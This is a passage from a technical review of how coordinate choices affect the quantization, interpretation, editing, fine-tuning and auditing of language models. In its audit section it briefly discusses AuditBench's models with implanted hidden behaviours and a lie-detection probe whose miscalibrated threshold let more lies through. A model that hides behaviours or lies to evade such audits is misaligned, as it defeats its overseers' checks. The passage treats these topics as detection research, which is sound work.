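The choice of rotation therefore changes the score by less than 1 point on the first model and about 5 on the last. Training a rotation doesn't always help, since QuaRot beats SpinQuant on two of the three models. With levels centred on zero, its usual setting, QuaRot scores only 70.45 per cent on the largest model, so comparisons that ignore this setting make SpinQuant look better than it is.

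Even reversing the signs of some coordinates can affect a quantized model's accuracy. Gim and colleagues describe a token in LLaMA-2 7B for which one of the 11,008 activations is 1,510. A Hadamard matrix spreads this activation evenly across the coordinates, but half the resulting values are near 14.4 and half near −14.4, with a spread of only about 0.55 around each. Most of the 16 quantization levels then fall in the empty space between the two clusters. Reversing the signs in one cluster brings all the values together, so the levels can be spaced much more closely. On LLaMA-3 70B, this raised QuaRot's accuracy from 72.28 to 72.73 per cent.

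Li (2026), in *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*, explains some of these differences mathematically. GPTQ is a widely used method that rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. When it stores weights at high precision with a variable-length code, it needs

½ log₂(arithmetic mean of π ÷ geometric mean of π)

more bits per weight than a method called WaterSIC, which gives each column its own step size. Here πₖ is the part of the k-th input's variance that the earlier inputs can't predict. Rotation changes the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean.

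For two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.01, the two values of π equal the variances, and the overhead is 1.17 bits. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees makes them correlated, changes the values of π to 0.505 and 0.0198, and reduces the overhead to 0.70 bits. PCA axes always make the inputs uncorrelated, and Li shows that they are the worst possible axes for GPTQ.

At two bits per weight, GPTQ gave Llama-3.1 8B a perplexity of 41.37 without rotation and 11.18 with a Hadamard rotation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The unrounded model scored 7.22. A simplified WaterSIC reached 10.37 without rotation. On 27 per cent of the layers Li examined, GPTQ did better with the original columns sorted into a suitable order than with the columns rotated at random.

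The best rotation also depends on what one measures. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a case in which training a rotation worsened perplexity slightly, from 11.99 to 12.12, but improved accuracy on a retrieval test by 2.9 percentage points. Bento and Seabra found the opposite on LLaMA-2 7B with four-bit weights and activations, where their method improved perplexity from 8.22 to 6.73 but lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks from 60.39 to 59.40 per cent. They measured perplexity on only one passage of 2,048 tokens, so the improvement in perplexity is less certain than it looks.

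### Simplified accounts on unfamiliar data

A simplified description can match a network on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small transformers that had learned to close brackets correctly. The training texts used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The test texts included familiar arrangements with different bracket types, arrangements that never occurred in training, and deeper nesting.

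The second attention layer in these models finds the most recent bracket that is still open. The team simplified its queries and keys by keeping only the directions with the most variation in a sample of 1,000 training texts. Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

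The retained directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original model needs for harder cases. With eight dimensions, the simplified model still failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, which doesn't require any sample of data. The simplified model reproduced the original's behaviour well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so an analyst relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

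They found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gaps were largest when they simplified an attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. The model then made the same prediction as the original for 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61 per cent in another language.

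These were small models, and the team simplified only one component at a time. Their method also depends on the choice of coordinates inside the head. They looked for the main directions in the queries and keys together, so doubling every query and halving every key would change which directions they kept without changing the head's scores. Nobody has checked how much of the gap this dependence explains.

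*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which use a similar dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input. Activations on any body of text concentrate in a few directions, and a dictionary trained on that text covers them. On different text, the main directions rotate. For example, if new activations lie along a single direction 30 degrees from the only one in the dictionary, projecting them onto the dictionary loses sin² 30°, or a quarter, of their squared length.

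For larger sets of directions, they prove upper and lower bounds on the extra loss, both proportional to the square of the distance between the old and new subspaces. Their repair rotates the dictionary onto the new subspace and then adjusts its entries, while each feature still responds to the same inputs. In tests that removed features and measured the effect on the model, the repaired dictionaries did at least as well as ones retrained on the new data.

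The proof covers only reconstruction accuracy, so those tests are the only evidence that the features explain the model's behaviour. The repair also requires activations from the new kind of text, so it can update an explanation after the inputs change but can't predict what the model will do with them.

### Predicting a head's role from invariants

All these failures involve descriptions that depend on coordinates or on a sample of data. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, asks whether a quantity that depends on neither can predict anything useful. The study covers models with RoPE, where the score for two tokens at distance Δ comes from the matrix G(Δ) = QᵀR(Δ)K. R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance, and G(0) is the ordinary QK product. Bento defines

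ρ = average of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of text the model can handle. Computing it requires only the weights. If Q and K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix and R turns the plane by an angle t, the ratio is 2 − 2 cos t. It is close to zero for a head that uses only slowly turning planes.

If ρ is zero, the scores can't depend on distance at any of the sampled values, whatever the input. A high ρ shows only that the head could use position. Induction heads complete a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Bento expected them to have low values because they match content wherever it appears.

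To test this, he ran four models on repeated random sequences, scored each head on how strongly it behaved like an induction head, and compared the scores with ρ. The table shows the rank correlation, which would be −1 if a head with lower ρ always had a higher score.

| Model | Rank correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
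| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

This invariant does predict behaviour, but not precisely. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so an analyst looking for its ten strongest induction heads would still have about 300 candidates. Bento also didn't compare ρ with a coordinate-dependent measure, so the study doesn't show that invariance makes ρ informative.

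Some changes that preserve the function can still change ρ. Adding the same amount to all of a token's attention scores has no effect after the softmax but can change ρ. Bento acknowledges this and says weight decay should keep such additions small. Moving the normalization step's gains into the weights can also change ρ.

He also tried using ρ to choose which heads to modify when adapting Mistral-7B to longer texts. Applying a standard method called YaRN to every head raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. But modifying half as many heads might raise perplexity less no matter which heads are chosen, and he reports no comparison with a random half.

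### How the five views account for these results

Someone who thinks that only invariants are real can easily accept the results on truncation and rounding. A truncated or rounded network computes a different function from the original, so these experiments don't compare two descriptions of the same function. The dependence on coordinates also comes partly from the method of approximation. Truncating WS removes this dependence on the input side, and WaterSIC reduces it for rounding. But an engineer who wants to predict how a four-bit model will perform still has to know its axes, because the computer rounds along them.

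The view that training favours one description explains why rounding works so badly in the original axes. Liu and colleagues measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for a normal distribution and higher when there are more extreme values. It was above 200 in many layers of LLaMA-2 7B, but about 3 in every layer after a random rotation. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made little difference. This is strong evidence that the original axes are special, but not that they are the best for understanding the model.

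The results on rounding are the strongest evidence for the view that descriptions are tools. PCA gives the best axes for dropping directions with the least squared error in the activations, but the worst axes for rounding with GPTQ. Even with a fixed rounding method, the best rotation can depend on whether the engineer cares about perplexity or retrieval.

Friedman and colleagues' experiments fit the view that rival accounts are different hypotheses, since a simplified model and the original behaved differently on new bracket arrangements. As with the frequency of learned representations in group networks, the useful evidence came from outside the data that both accounts already fitted. The experiments also support the view that current tests admit too many descriptions, because a wrong account agreed almost perfectly with the original on familiar arrangements. How serious this problem is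 depends on whether researchers can find inputs that expose such differences. Friedman and colleagues could work out which cases to try because they knew the rules of the bracket language, but nobody has comparable rules for the text that a large language model will process.

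## Does the choice affect edits to a model?

Two networks that give the same output on every input can give different outputs after someone applies the same editing recipe to both. In the two-unit example, setting the second unit to zero left an output of 2 in one version and 3 in the other. Some recipes avoid this problem because everything they use changes along with the coordinates. Others rely on lengths or right angles, so their result depends on a metric.

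### Adding a vector and projecting one out

The change of coordinates D turns the activation h into Dh and a steering vector v into Dv. Adding Dv with strength α gives D(h + αv), the original steered activation in the new coordinates, so the rest of the network gives the same output. In the two-unit example, adding (0, 1) to (2, 1) raises the output from 3 to 4. In the new coordinates, (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), the steered activation is (4, 2), and the output is again 4. If the engineer adds the vector without converting it, as McCann did when moving steering vectors between separately trained models, the steered activation is (3, 2) and the output stays at 3.

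The usual way of finding a steering vector also works in any coordinates. The engineer averages the activations on prompts that show a trait, does the same for prompts that show its opposite, and subtracts one average from the other. Averages and differences convert between coordinates the same way single activations do. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on the character count, which replaced one average activation with another, therefore works in any coordinates too. But rescaling the steering vector to length 1 before adding it requires a metric.

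Projection is different. Engineers use it to remove a direction u from an activation, for example to stop a model from using a person's gender. The standard formula subtracts

(uᵀh / uᵀu) u

from h, which leaves a vector perpendicular to u. If u = (1, 0) and h = (2, 1), the result is (0, 1) and the output falls from 3 to 1. In the new coordinates, u is still (1, 0) but h is (3, 1). The result is again (0, 1), but the readout is now (1, 0), so the output falls to 0. The engineer removed the same direction from two equivalent networks and got two different answers.

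The direction u determines the line along which h should move. To decide how far to move it, the engineer needs a probe p, whose dot product with h measures how much of u is present. Subtracting (p·h / p·u)u works in any coordinates, because dot products between probes and vectors stay the same when the coordinates change. The standard formula uses u as its own probe, which is justified only if using the ordinary metric is justified.

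*LEACE* (2023) derives the probe from data. The method is meant to stop every linear classifier from detecting a concept, which happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. With two classes, the edit must remove the difference u between their averages. Many projections do this, and they differ in what else they change. If μ is the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the projection that changes the activations least subtracts

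(uᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / uᵀΣ⁻¹u) u

The paper proves that this projection is the best under every metric, even though "least" seems to require choosing one. With two classes, the best change always lies along u. A new metric multiplies every squared length along that line by the same number, so it can't affect which change is smallest. The covariance converts in a way that cancels D, so equivalent networks get equivalent edits.

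The researchers removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of seven language models, using either LEACE or SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions had no effect. Someone who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. SAL also doesn't use μ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the covariance.

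Even the least-change projection can badly damage a model. It raised the loss of the largest Pythia model from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. The theorem shows that the projection changes the activations as little as possible, but the later layers may be very sensitive to a small change.

### The smallest change to a weight matrix

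A permanent edit changes the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by W, and an engineer wants the input k, called a key, to produce the output v. The change Δ must satisfy Δk = r, where r = v − Wk is the correction. Infinitely many matrices do this, and a natural choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. Each row of Δ must have a given dot product with k. The shortest such row points along k, because any part perpendicular to k adds length without affecting the dot product. This gives

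Δ = r kᵀ / kᵀk

The edit then adds Δq to the output for another key q. Δq is the correction multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk, so the output does not change if q is perpendicular to k.

In other coordinates, the keys are Dk and Dq, and the fraction becomes

(Dk)ᵀ(Dq) / (Dk)ᵀ(Dk) = kᵀGq / kᵀGk, where G = DᵀD

For k = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), the results are as follows.

| Metric G | kᵀGq | kᵀGk | Share of the correction that q receives |
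|---|---|---|---|
| rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), from the two-unit example | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose k is the key for the Space Needle, which the engineer wants the model to place in Paris, and q is the key for another landmark. The edit leaves the other landmark unchanged in one version of the network, but applies half or all of the correction to it in the others. The versions were equivalent before the edit, and each edit is the smallest possible in its own version's coordinates.

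Engineers usually edit the last matrix of an MLP, where the keys have already passed through a nonlinear function. Reparameterization there can at most reorder and rescale the units, but rescaling is enough to cause the problem. If k = (1, 1) and q = (0, 1), the share is 0.5. Doubling the first unit changes k to (2, 1) and lowers the share to 0.2.

### Weighting by the covariance of the keys

ROME, an editing method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced, removes this dependence. They treat the matrix as a memory that already stores many keys, which form the columns of a matrix K. The new matrix must store the new fact exactly and reproduce the old outputs as closely as possible. They therefore measure the size of a change by its total squared effect on the old keys:

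‖ΔK‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

Up to a constant factor, C is the covariance of the keys without subtracting their average. Minimizing this quantity subject to Δk = r gives

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / kᵀC⁻¹k

and q now receives the fraction kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k. A change of coordinates turns C into DCDᵀ, and D cancels:

(Dk)ᵀ(DCDᵀ)⁻¹(Dq) = kᵀC⁻¹q

If C is the identity in the original coordinates of the table above, q receives nothing in any of the three versions. LEACE's formula is a special case in which u is both the key and the correction.

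The edit no longer depends on coordinates, but it does depend on the text used to estimate C. Meng and colleagues used a sample of Wikipedia. Kwon, Kim and colleagues point out in *Moir* (2026) that choosing this text amounts to choosing a metric. Suppose the variance of the keys on Wikipedia is a hundred times smaller along the second axis than along the first, so that C has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. For k = (1, 1), the key (1, 0) then receives 1 per cent of the correction and (0, 1) receives 99 per cent. Concentrating the correction on the second axis is sensible if nothing uses that axis, but harmful if the model needs it for arithmetic.

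Kwon and colleagues found damage of this kind when they tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two successors of ROME that insert many facts. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, a version of the OLMo-2 model solved 35.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when C came from Wikipedia and 48.5 per cent when it came from a sample of the model's own training data. The new facts carried over slightly less well to rephrased questions when C came from the training data. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9 per cent of the same problems when C came from text the model itself had generated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it came from Wikipedia.

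They also prove that a metric on the layer's outputs does not affect the least-change edit. For a single fact, the best change is the correction r multiplied by a row of numbers, and a new output metric only multiplies the measured size of that change by a constant. Once the engineer has fixed the target v, only the metric on keys affects the edit.

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a stricter rule that the change must have no effect on the protected keys (ΔK = 0). This rule needs no metric, because whether it holds doesn't depend on the coordinates. But many changes may satisfy it, and choosing the smallest again requires a metric. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the protection is only approximate in practice, because engineers estimate the protected directions from a limited sample of keys.

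### How well weight edits work

In the original tests, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for 99.8 per cent of 10,000 facts after ROME edited it, but later evaluations found much lower success rates. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual tests with conditions closer to real use. Under the more realistic conditions, ROME's success rate for single edits fell from 96.4 to 74.1 per cent on one set of questions and from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent on another.

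Long series of edits are harder still. *ALOE* (2026) reports that, in tests with up to 1,301 edits, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effect on two Llama models. On Qwen3-8B, ROME still inserted facts, but at most 20 per cent of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that weight edits consistently damaged models' core abilities. Retrieving the new facts and placing them in the prompt worked better in every condition tested.

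Their explanation also concerns how the size of a change is measured. Activations vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the same size of change can be negligible relative to normal variation in one direction and enormous in another. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the typical scale of activations is about 100 million times larger in the most variable direction than in the least variable one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest changes relative to normal variation were in the directions that vary least.

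Ren and colleagues don't assume that these directions carry meaning, so a change that is large by this measure may still be harmless. If the change does cause the damage, a better output metric won't help, because Kwon and colleagues show that the metric cancels out. The engineer would have to choose a different target v.

### Fine-tuning with Adam

Most people change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that the result can depend on the choice of coordinates. The Adam optimizer keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. The coordinates matter because rotating a vector and then squaring its entries gives a different result from squaring first. For example, rotating (3, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83),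 whose squares are 2 and 8, while squaring first gives (9, 1), which the rotation turns into (5.66, 7.07).

Adam's first step uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by nearly the same amount. For the gradient (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates the signs are also (1, 1), but rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), which is 45 degrees from the original step. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs causes no such difference. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it takes the same step however the coordinates are rotated.

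Singh shows that a rule that uses only the current gradient matrix G respects rotations if and only if its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between rows of G, which rotation preserves.

Singh compared how well nine optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates, recovered a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements. Infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements. The model represented its solution as a product UVᵀ, which doesn't change when both factors are rotated together. The table shows the average relative error over three random seeds, with each optimizer at its best learning rate.

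| Optimizer | Respects rotations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 |
| Adam with one shared average for all weights | yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 |

The two groups don't overlap, but the separation didn't hold in every test. On larger problems, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, while Signum found the hidden matrix almost exactly when it had more steps. Restoring the symmetry in Adam while keeping a separate step size for each row of a factor closed only about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and the version with one shared average. Rotating Adam's starting point changed the matrix it found by a third of the matrix's size, but did not change its average accuracy. The choice of coordinates therefore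 affects which solution Adam finds, but explains only part of its higher error.

Gradient descent also depends on the choice of coordinates. An attention head computes the same output if its queries are multiplied by any invertible matrix and its keys are adjusted to compensate, but a gradient step has the same effect only if that matrix is a rotation. If the queries and keys are each scaled by a single number, a small step changes the product of the two numbers by an amount proportional to the sum of their squares. The product therefore changes about twice as fast from 4 × 1 as from 2 × 2.

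To test attention heads, Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of each head. Both then trained on the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as those of a pair that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their QK products differed by 56 per cent. With gradient descent, the difference stayed at the level of rounding error.

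The QK product is an invariant, so the two networks had learned different attention patterns rather than the same pattern in different coordinates. Their accuracy on new sums differed by at most 0.23 percentage points but was only about 40 per cent. Training had left much of the function undetermined, so the networks could differ considerably.

The same thing happens in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Rotating the inner coordinates of B and A does not change the correction. After one Adam step, the corrections in two equivalent copies were already 79 per cent apart. By the end of training, they were 97 per cent apart on modular addition and 28 per cent apart on text.

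The difference hardly affected performance on text. The two copies' losses differed by less than 0.001, and averaging their corrections barely hurt performance. Singh also fine-tuned rotated and unrotated copies of GPT-2 small. After he rotated them back into alignment, their average performed as well as the separate copies. The choice of coordinates therefore matters for predicting or explaining the exact weights that fine-tuning will produce, but the evidence that it affects the quality of an ordinary fine-tuned language model is weak.

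Respecting rotations is also not always an advantage. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the largest components of a solution first, so it tends to find low-rank matrices. This helps if the hidden matrix has low rank, as in Singh's test problem. Singh then added a higher-rank component to that matrix. Without this component, the error was 0.112 for gradient descent and 0.542 for Adam. When it made up a quarter of the matrix's squared size, the errors were 0.727 and 0.776. Muon stopped outperforming gradient descent once the added component exceeded about 4 per cent of the squared size.

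Singh also filled in missing entries in four satellite and aerial images, using two amounts of data for each. With each method at its best learning rate, Adam had clearly lower error than gradient descent in three of the eight comparisons, and gradient descent had clearly lower error in none. On the original problem, the shared-average version of Adam needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the measurements.

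### Many steering vectors with one effect

A steering vector correctly converted to another basis keeps its effect, but other vectors may have the same effect. In the two-unit example the output is a + b, so adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) raises it by 1. These vectors differ by multiples of (1, −1), which doesn't affect the output. They are different interventions on the same network, written in the same basis, so agreeing on a basis wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

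Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to language models. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the token scores with respect to the activations at some layer. Steering with a vector v at a small strength α changes the scores by approximately αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves αJv the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that a vector's effect on behaviour can't show that its direction is the one that represents a concept such as honesty.

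The argument requires a direction that has no effect on any prompt. Such a direction may not exist, because a language model has far more token scores than activation coordinates. As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary over 200 prompts and found noticeable variation in only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama model, and in 116 to 139 of the 2,048 dimensions of a Qwen model.

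But a direction in which activations don't vary can still affect the output. If the second unit in the example were constant on every prompt, this method would classify it as having no effect, even though raising it by 1 raises the output by 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions in which activations don't vary are the same ones that don't affect the output.

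They also tested steering directly, for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector to it, and used classifiers to score the text generated with the original and altered vectors. They expressed the difference between the scores in standard deviations and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors per trait, the difference exceeded the threshold for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another test, on different kinds of prompt, some differences reached about 0.7.

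Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This agreement is informative only if both vectors clearly change the trait, because any two weak vectors would also seem equivalent. However, the paper's tables of trait scores don't compare steering with no steering.

The token scores show more clearly that the vectors were not equivalent. If they were, adding a perpendicular vector would leave the scores unchanged. In Qwen, it changed them by 85 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector itself did, and in Llama by 54 to 84 per cent. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this change was smaller than the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. But the ratio in Qwen was about 0.7, which is what one would expect if all directions mattered equally, because two perpendicular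 vectors of length 1 are √2 apart and 1/√2 is about 0.71.

The experiments therefore show that many vectors have similar effects on a trait score, but not that they have the same effect on behaviour. Even so, we can't infer from a successful steering vector that the trait has a unique direction. An engineer who only wants to change the trait can use any of these vectors, after checking for side effects that the trait score doesn't measure.

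Whether steering works at all is a separate problem. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that its effect varies considerably with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. The paper measures this alignment by average cosine similarity, which depends on the metric, even though the effect of a correctly converted steering vector does not.

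### Which edits need a justified metric

An editing method needs a metric if it has to decide what counts as small, perpendicular or closest.

| Edit | What it requires besides the network |
|---|---|
| Adding a given vector, or copying in another input's activation | correct conversion of the vector |
| Removing a whole attention head | nothing |
| Projecting out a direction with a given probe | correct conversion of both |
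| Projecting out a direction at right angles | a metric on activations |
| Smallest weight change in the ordinary sense | a metric on keys |
| ROME, MEMIT and LEACE | a sample of text, which supplies the metric |
| Fine-tuning with gradient descent | a metric on the weights |
| Fine-tuning with Adam | a particular set of axes |

The covariance of the keys is a better metric than one chosen for convenience or because the model happens to be stored in certain coordinates, neither of which justifies the choice. It measures how much an edit disturbs the outputs for other inputs, which the engineer cares about. However, it is only as good as the sample of text used to estimate it, as the damage to mathematics shows. Adam's axes are easier to defend inside an MLP, where the nonlinear function singles out the units, than inside an attention head or a LoRA correction, where nothing in the computation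 distinguishes one rotated set of axes from another.

An engineer can adapt Singh's test to check whether an editing method depends on coordinates. The engineer applies the method to both the original model and a reparameterized copy, then compares the outputs of the two edited models. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the edit depends on a choice of coordinates that someone needs to justify.

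## Does the choice affect safety audits?

Errors caused by the choice of coordinates are harder to notice in an audit than in an edit. An edit that depends on coordinates changes how the model behaves, so tests of its outputs can reveal the problem, whereas such an audit changes only the auditor's conclusion.

The choice of description can't affect audits that only send prompts and read the answers, because equivalent networks answer every prompt alike. *AuditBench* (2026) introduces 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours and an automated investigator that tries to uncover them. The investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model, though tools that read its internals can help. The choice can affect an audit that infers from activations or weights whether a model has some property, such as a tendency to lie. Such an audit usually computes a score and compares it with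 a threshold.

A probe's threshold matters as much as its score. *Did you lie?* (2026) re-examines a published lie-detection probe whose threshold was meant to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the calibration texts. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all those texts, rather than from each text's average score. Correcting this lowered the share of lies the probe caught on a role-playing dataset from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

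### Claims about a file and claims about a function

Suppose an auditor of the two-unit network flags any input that raises the first unit above 2.5. The auditor passes an input that produces the activation (2, 1). In the reparameterized copy, the same input produces (3, 1), and the auditor flags it. The rule gives a definite answer for each weight file, but both files compute the same function, so the answer can't be a fact about the function.

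A linear probe avoids this problem if the auditor converts it to the new coordinates, because every input then keeps its score and the old threshold still works. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, study which families of probes always contain the converted version. They prove that if a family of continuous scores has a finite number of free parameters and is closed under addition, scaling, and every invertible linear change and shift of the activations, it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree 1 case.

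Probes that may read only one unit can give different results for equivalent descriptions. In the two-unit example, no single unit equals a + b, but applying D makes the first unit equal to it. An auditor searching for a single unit that tracks the output would therefore find none in the original file and one in the transformed file.

The way people train linear probes can bring back the dependence on the choice of description. A common training method penalizes large probe weights, and their size depends on a metric. The same method used on two equivalent files can therefore produce probes that are not conversions of each other.

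### Counting components against shuffled data

Karasan turns the requirement into a test. Let the rows of X be a model's activations on a retrieved text, let the rows of A be its activations on an answer, and let R be a rotation that the architecture permits. A score T that describes the function must satisfy

T(XR, AR) = T(X, A)

The test case is parallel analysis, a statistical method for deciding how many directions in a dataset carry real structure. It calculates the variance along each principal direction, then shuffles the values of each coordinate separately and calculates the variances again. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. Starting with the direction of largest variance, the method keeps each direction whose variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results and stops at the first that doesn't.

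Suppose many activations vary only along the first of two axes, with variance 4. Shuffling each coordinate separately leaves the largest variance in any direction at 4, because the second coordinate is constant, so the method finds no structure. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same data two perfectly correlated coordinates, each with variance 2. The largest variance in the real data is still 4, but shuffling now breaks the correlation and lowers it to about 2, so the method finds one component.

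Karasan proves that the average covariance matrix after shuffling is the diagonal of the original. A rotation changes that diagonal but not the variances along the principal directions. The method therefore compares a quantity that doesn't depend on the axes with one that does.

A better way of shuffling would not help, because Karasan proves that no reference built only from the activations can simultaneously preserve the values in every coordinate exactly, rotate along with the data, and change the covariance. If the reference rotates with the data, it must preserve the distribution of values along every direction, because a rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate axis. Those distributions determine the full set of points, so the reference can only be the original activations in a different order, which leaves the covariance unchanged. The proof requires that all rotations be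 allowed, which is true for models with RMSNorm but not LayerNorm. For LayerNorm, Karasan gives a separate example in which the count changes from zero to one.

Karasan tested whether this affects decisions, using five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and questions about company filings, scientific papers and general knowledge. The score measures how much of the answer's activations lies in the directions that parallel analysis selects from the retrieved text. A threshold on the score then classifies the text as containing or lacking the evidence needed for the answer. Karasan applied five rotations to each model, all of which left the outputs the same up to rounding error. The 25 distinct rotations, each tested on three subjects, gave 75 comparisons.

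In the median comparison, 26 per cent of the classifications changed. Karasan also repeated the analysis on the four models with RMSNorm, using new random shuffles but no rotation. None of the 1,200 classifications changed, although 74 component counts did, so randomness in the shuffling can't explain the changed classifications in the original comparison.

The full scoring method also rescales every coordinate to the same variance, and this step depends on the axes too. When Karasan removed it, the real variances stayed fixed under rotation, but 1,141 of the 1,200 component counts still changed. The shuffled reference is therefore a cause of the changes in the counts, but this test doesn't show how much of the 26 per cent comes from the reference and how much from the rescaling.

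Some classifications may also have changed because the threshold was outdated. Karasan chose each threshold in the original coordinates and kept it after the rotation, so a general shift in the scores would change many classifications even if the texts stayed in the same order. Resetting the threshold would correct only some of the changes, because in the median comparison the two texts for a question switched order in 10 per cent of cases.

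Two alternative scores use only dot products between activation vectors, which rotations preserve. These scores changed by less than one part in ten million when the activations were rotated. They also ranked texts with the evidence above texts without it about as well as the original score did, with median AUCs of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703. However, all three scores did only slightly better than the model's own probability for the answer, which reached 0.689 without using the model's internals.

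### Similarity and nearest neighbours

An auditor who finds one suspicious activation may look for others like it. In Cain's digit recognizer, switching coordinates changed which activations were nearest neighbours but left every prediction the same. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the switch had an average Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by distinct items across both lists) of 0.72. That corresponds to a little over eight shared neighbours, so about one in six was replaced, rather than the roughly 28 per cent Cain describes.

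The image classifier gave almost the same overlap, although its cosine similarities changed by only 0.05 on average, less than half as much. A small average change in similarity can therefore accompany a larger change in which cases an auditor would inspect.

In a model with RMSNorm, the permitted linear changes to the residual stream are essentially rotations, which preserve cosine similarity. Cosine similarities there are therefore much safer to use than those between queries inside an attention head. But even a similarity that doesn't depend on the choice of description can be a poor measure of what an auditor cares about. In the digit recognizer, the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening, so a few directions dominated every similarity.

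### Gradients as evidence of importance

Researchers often judge how much a component matters by the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tests whether these judgements survive a change of coordinates. Multiplying an attention head's queries by c and dividing its keys by c preserves the function, but it divides the gradient of the query weights by c and multiplies that of the key weights by c. The head's combined gradient size S therefore satisfies

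S² = ac² + b/c²

where a and b are the squared gradient sizes for the keys and the queries before the change.

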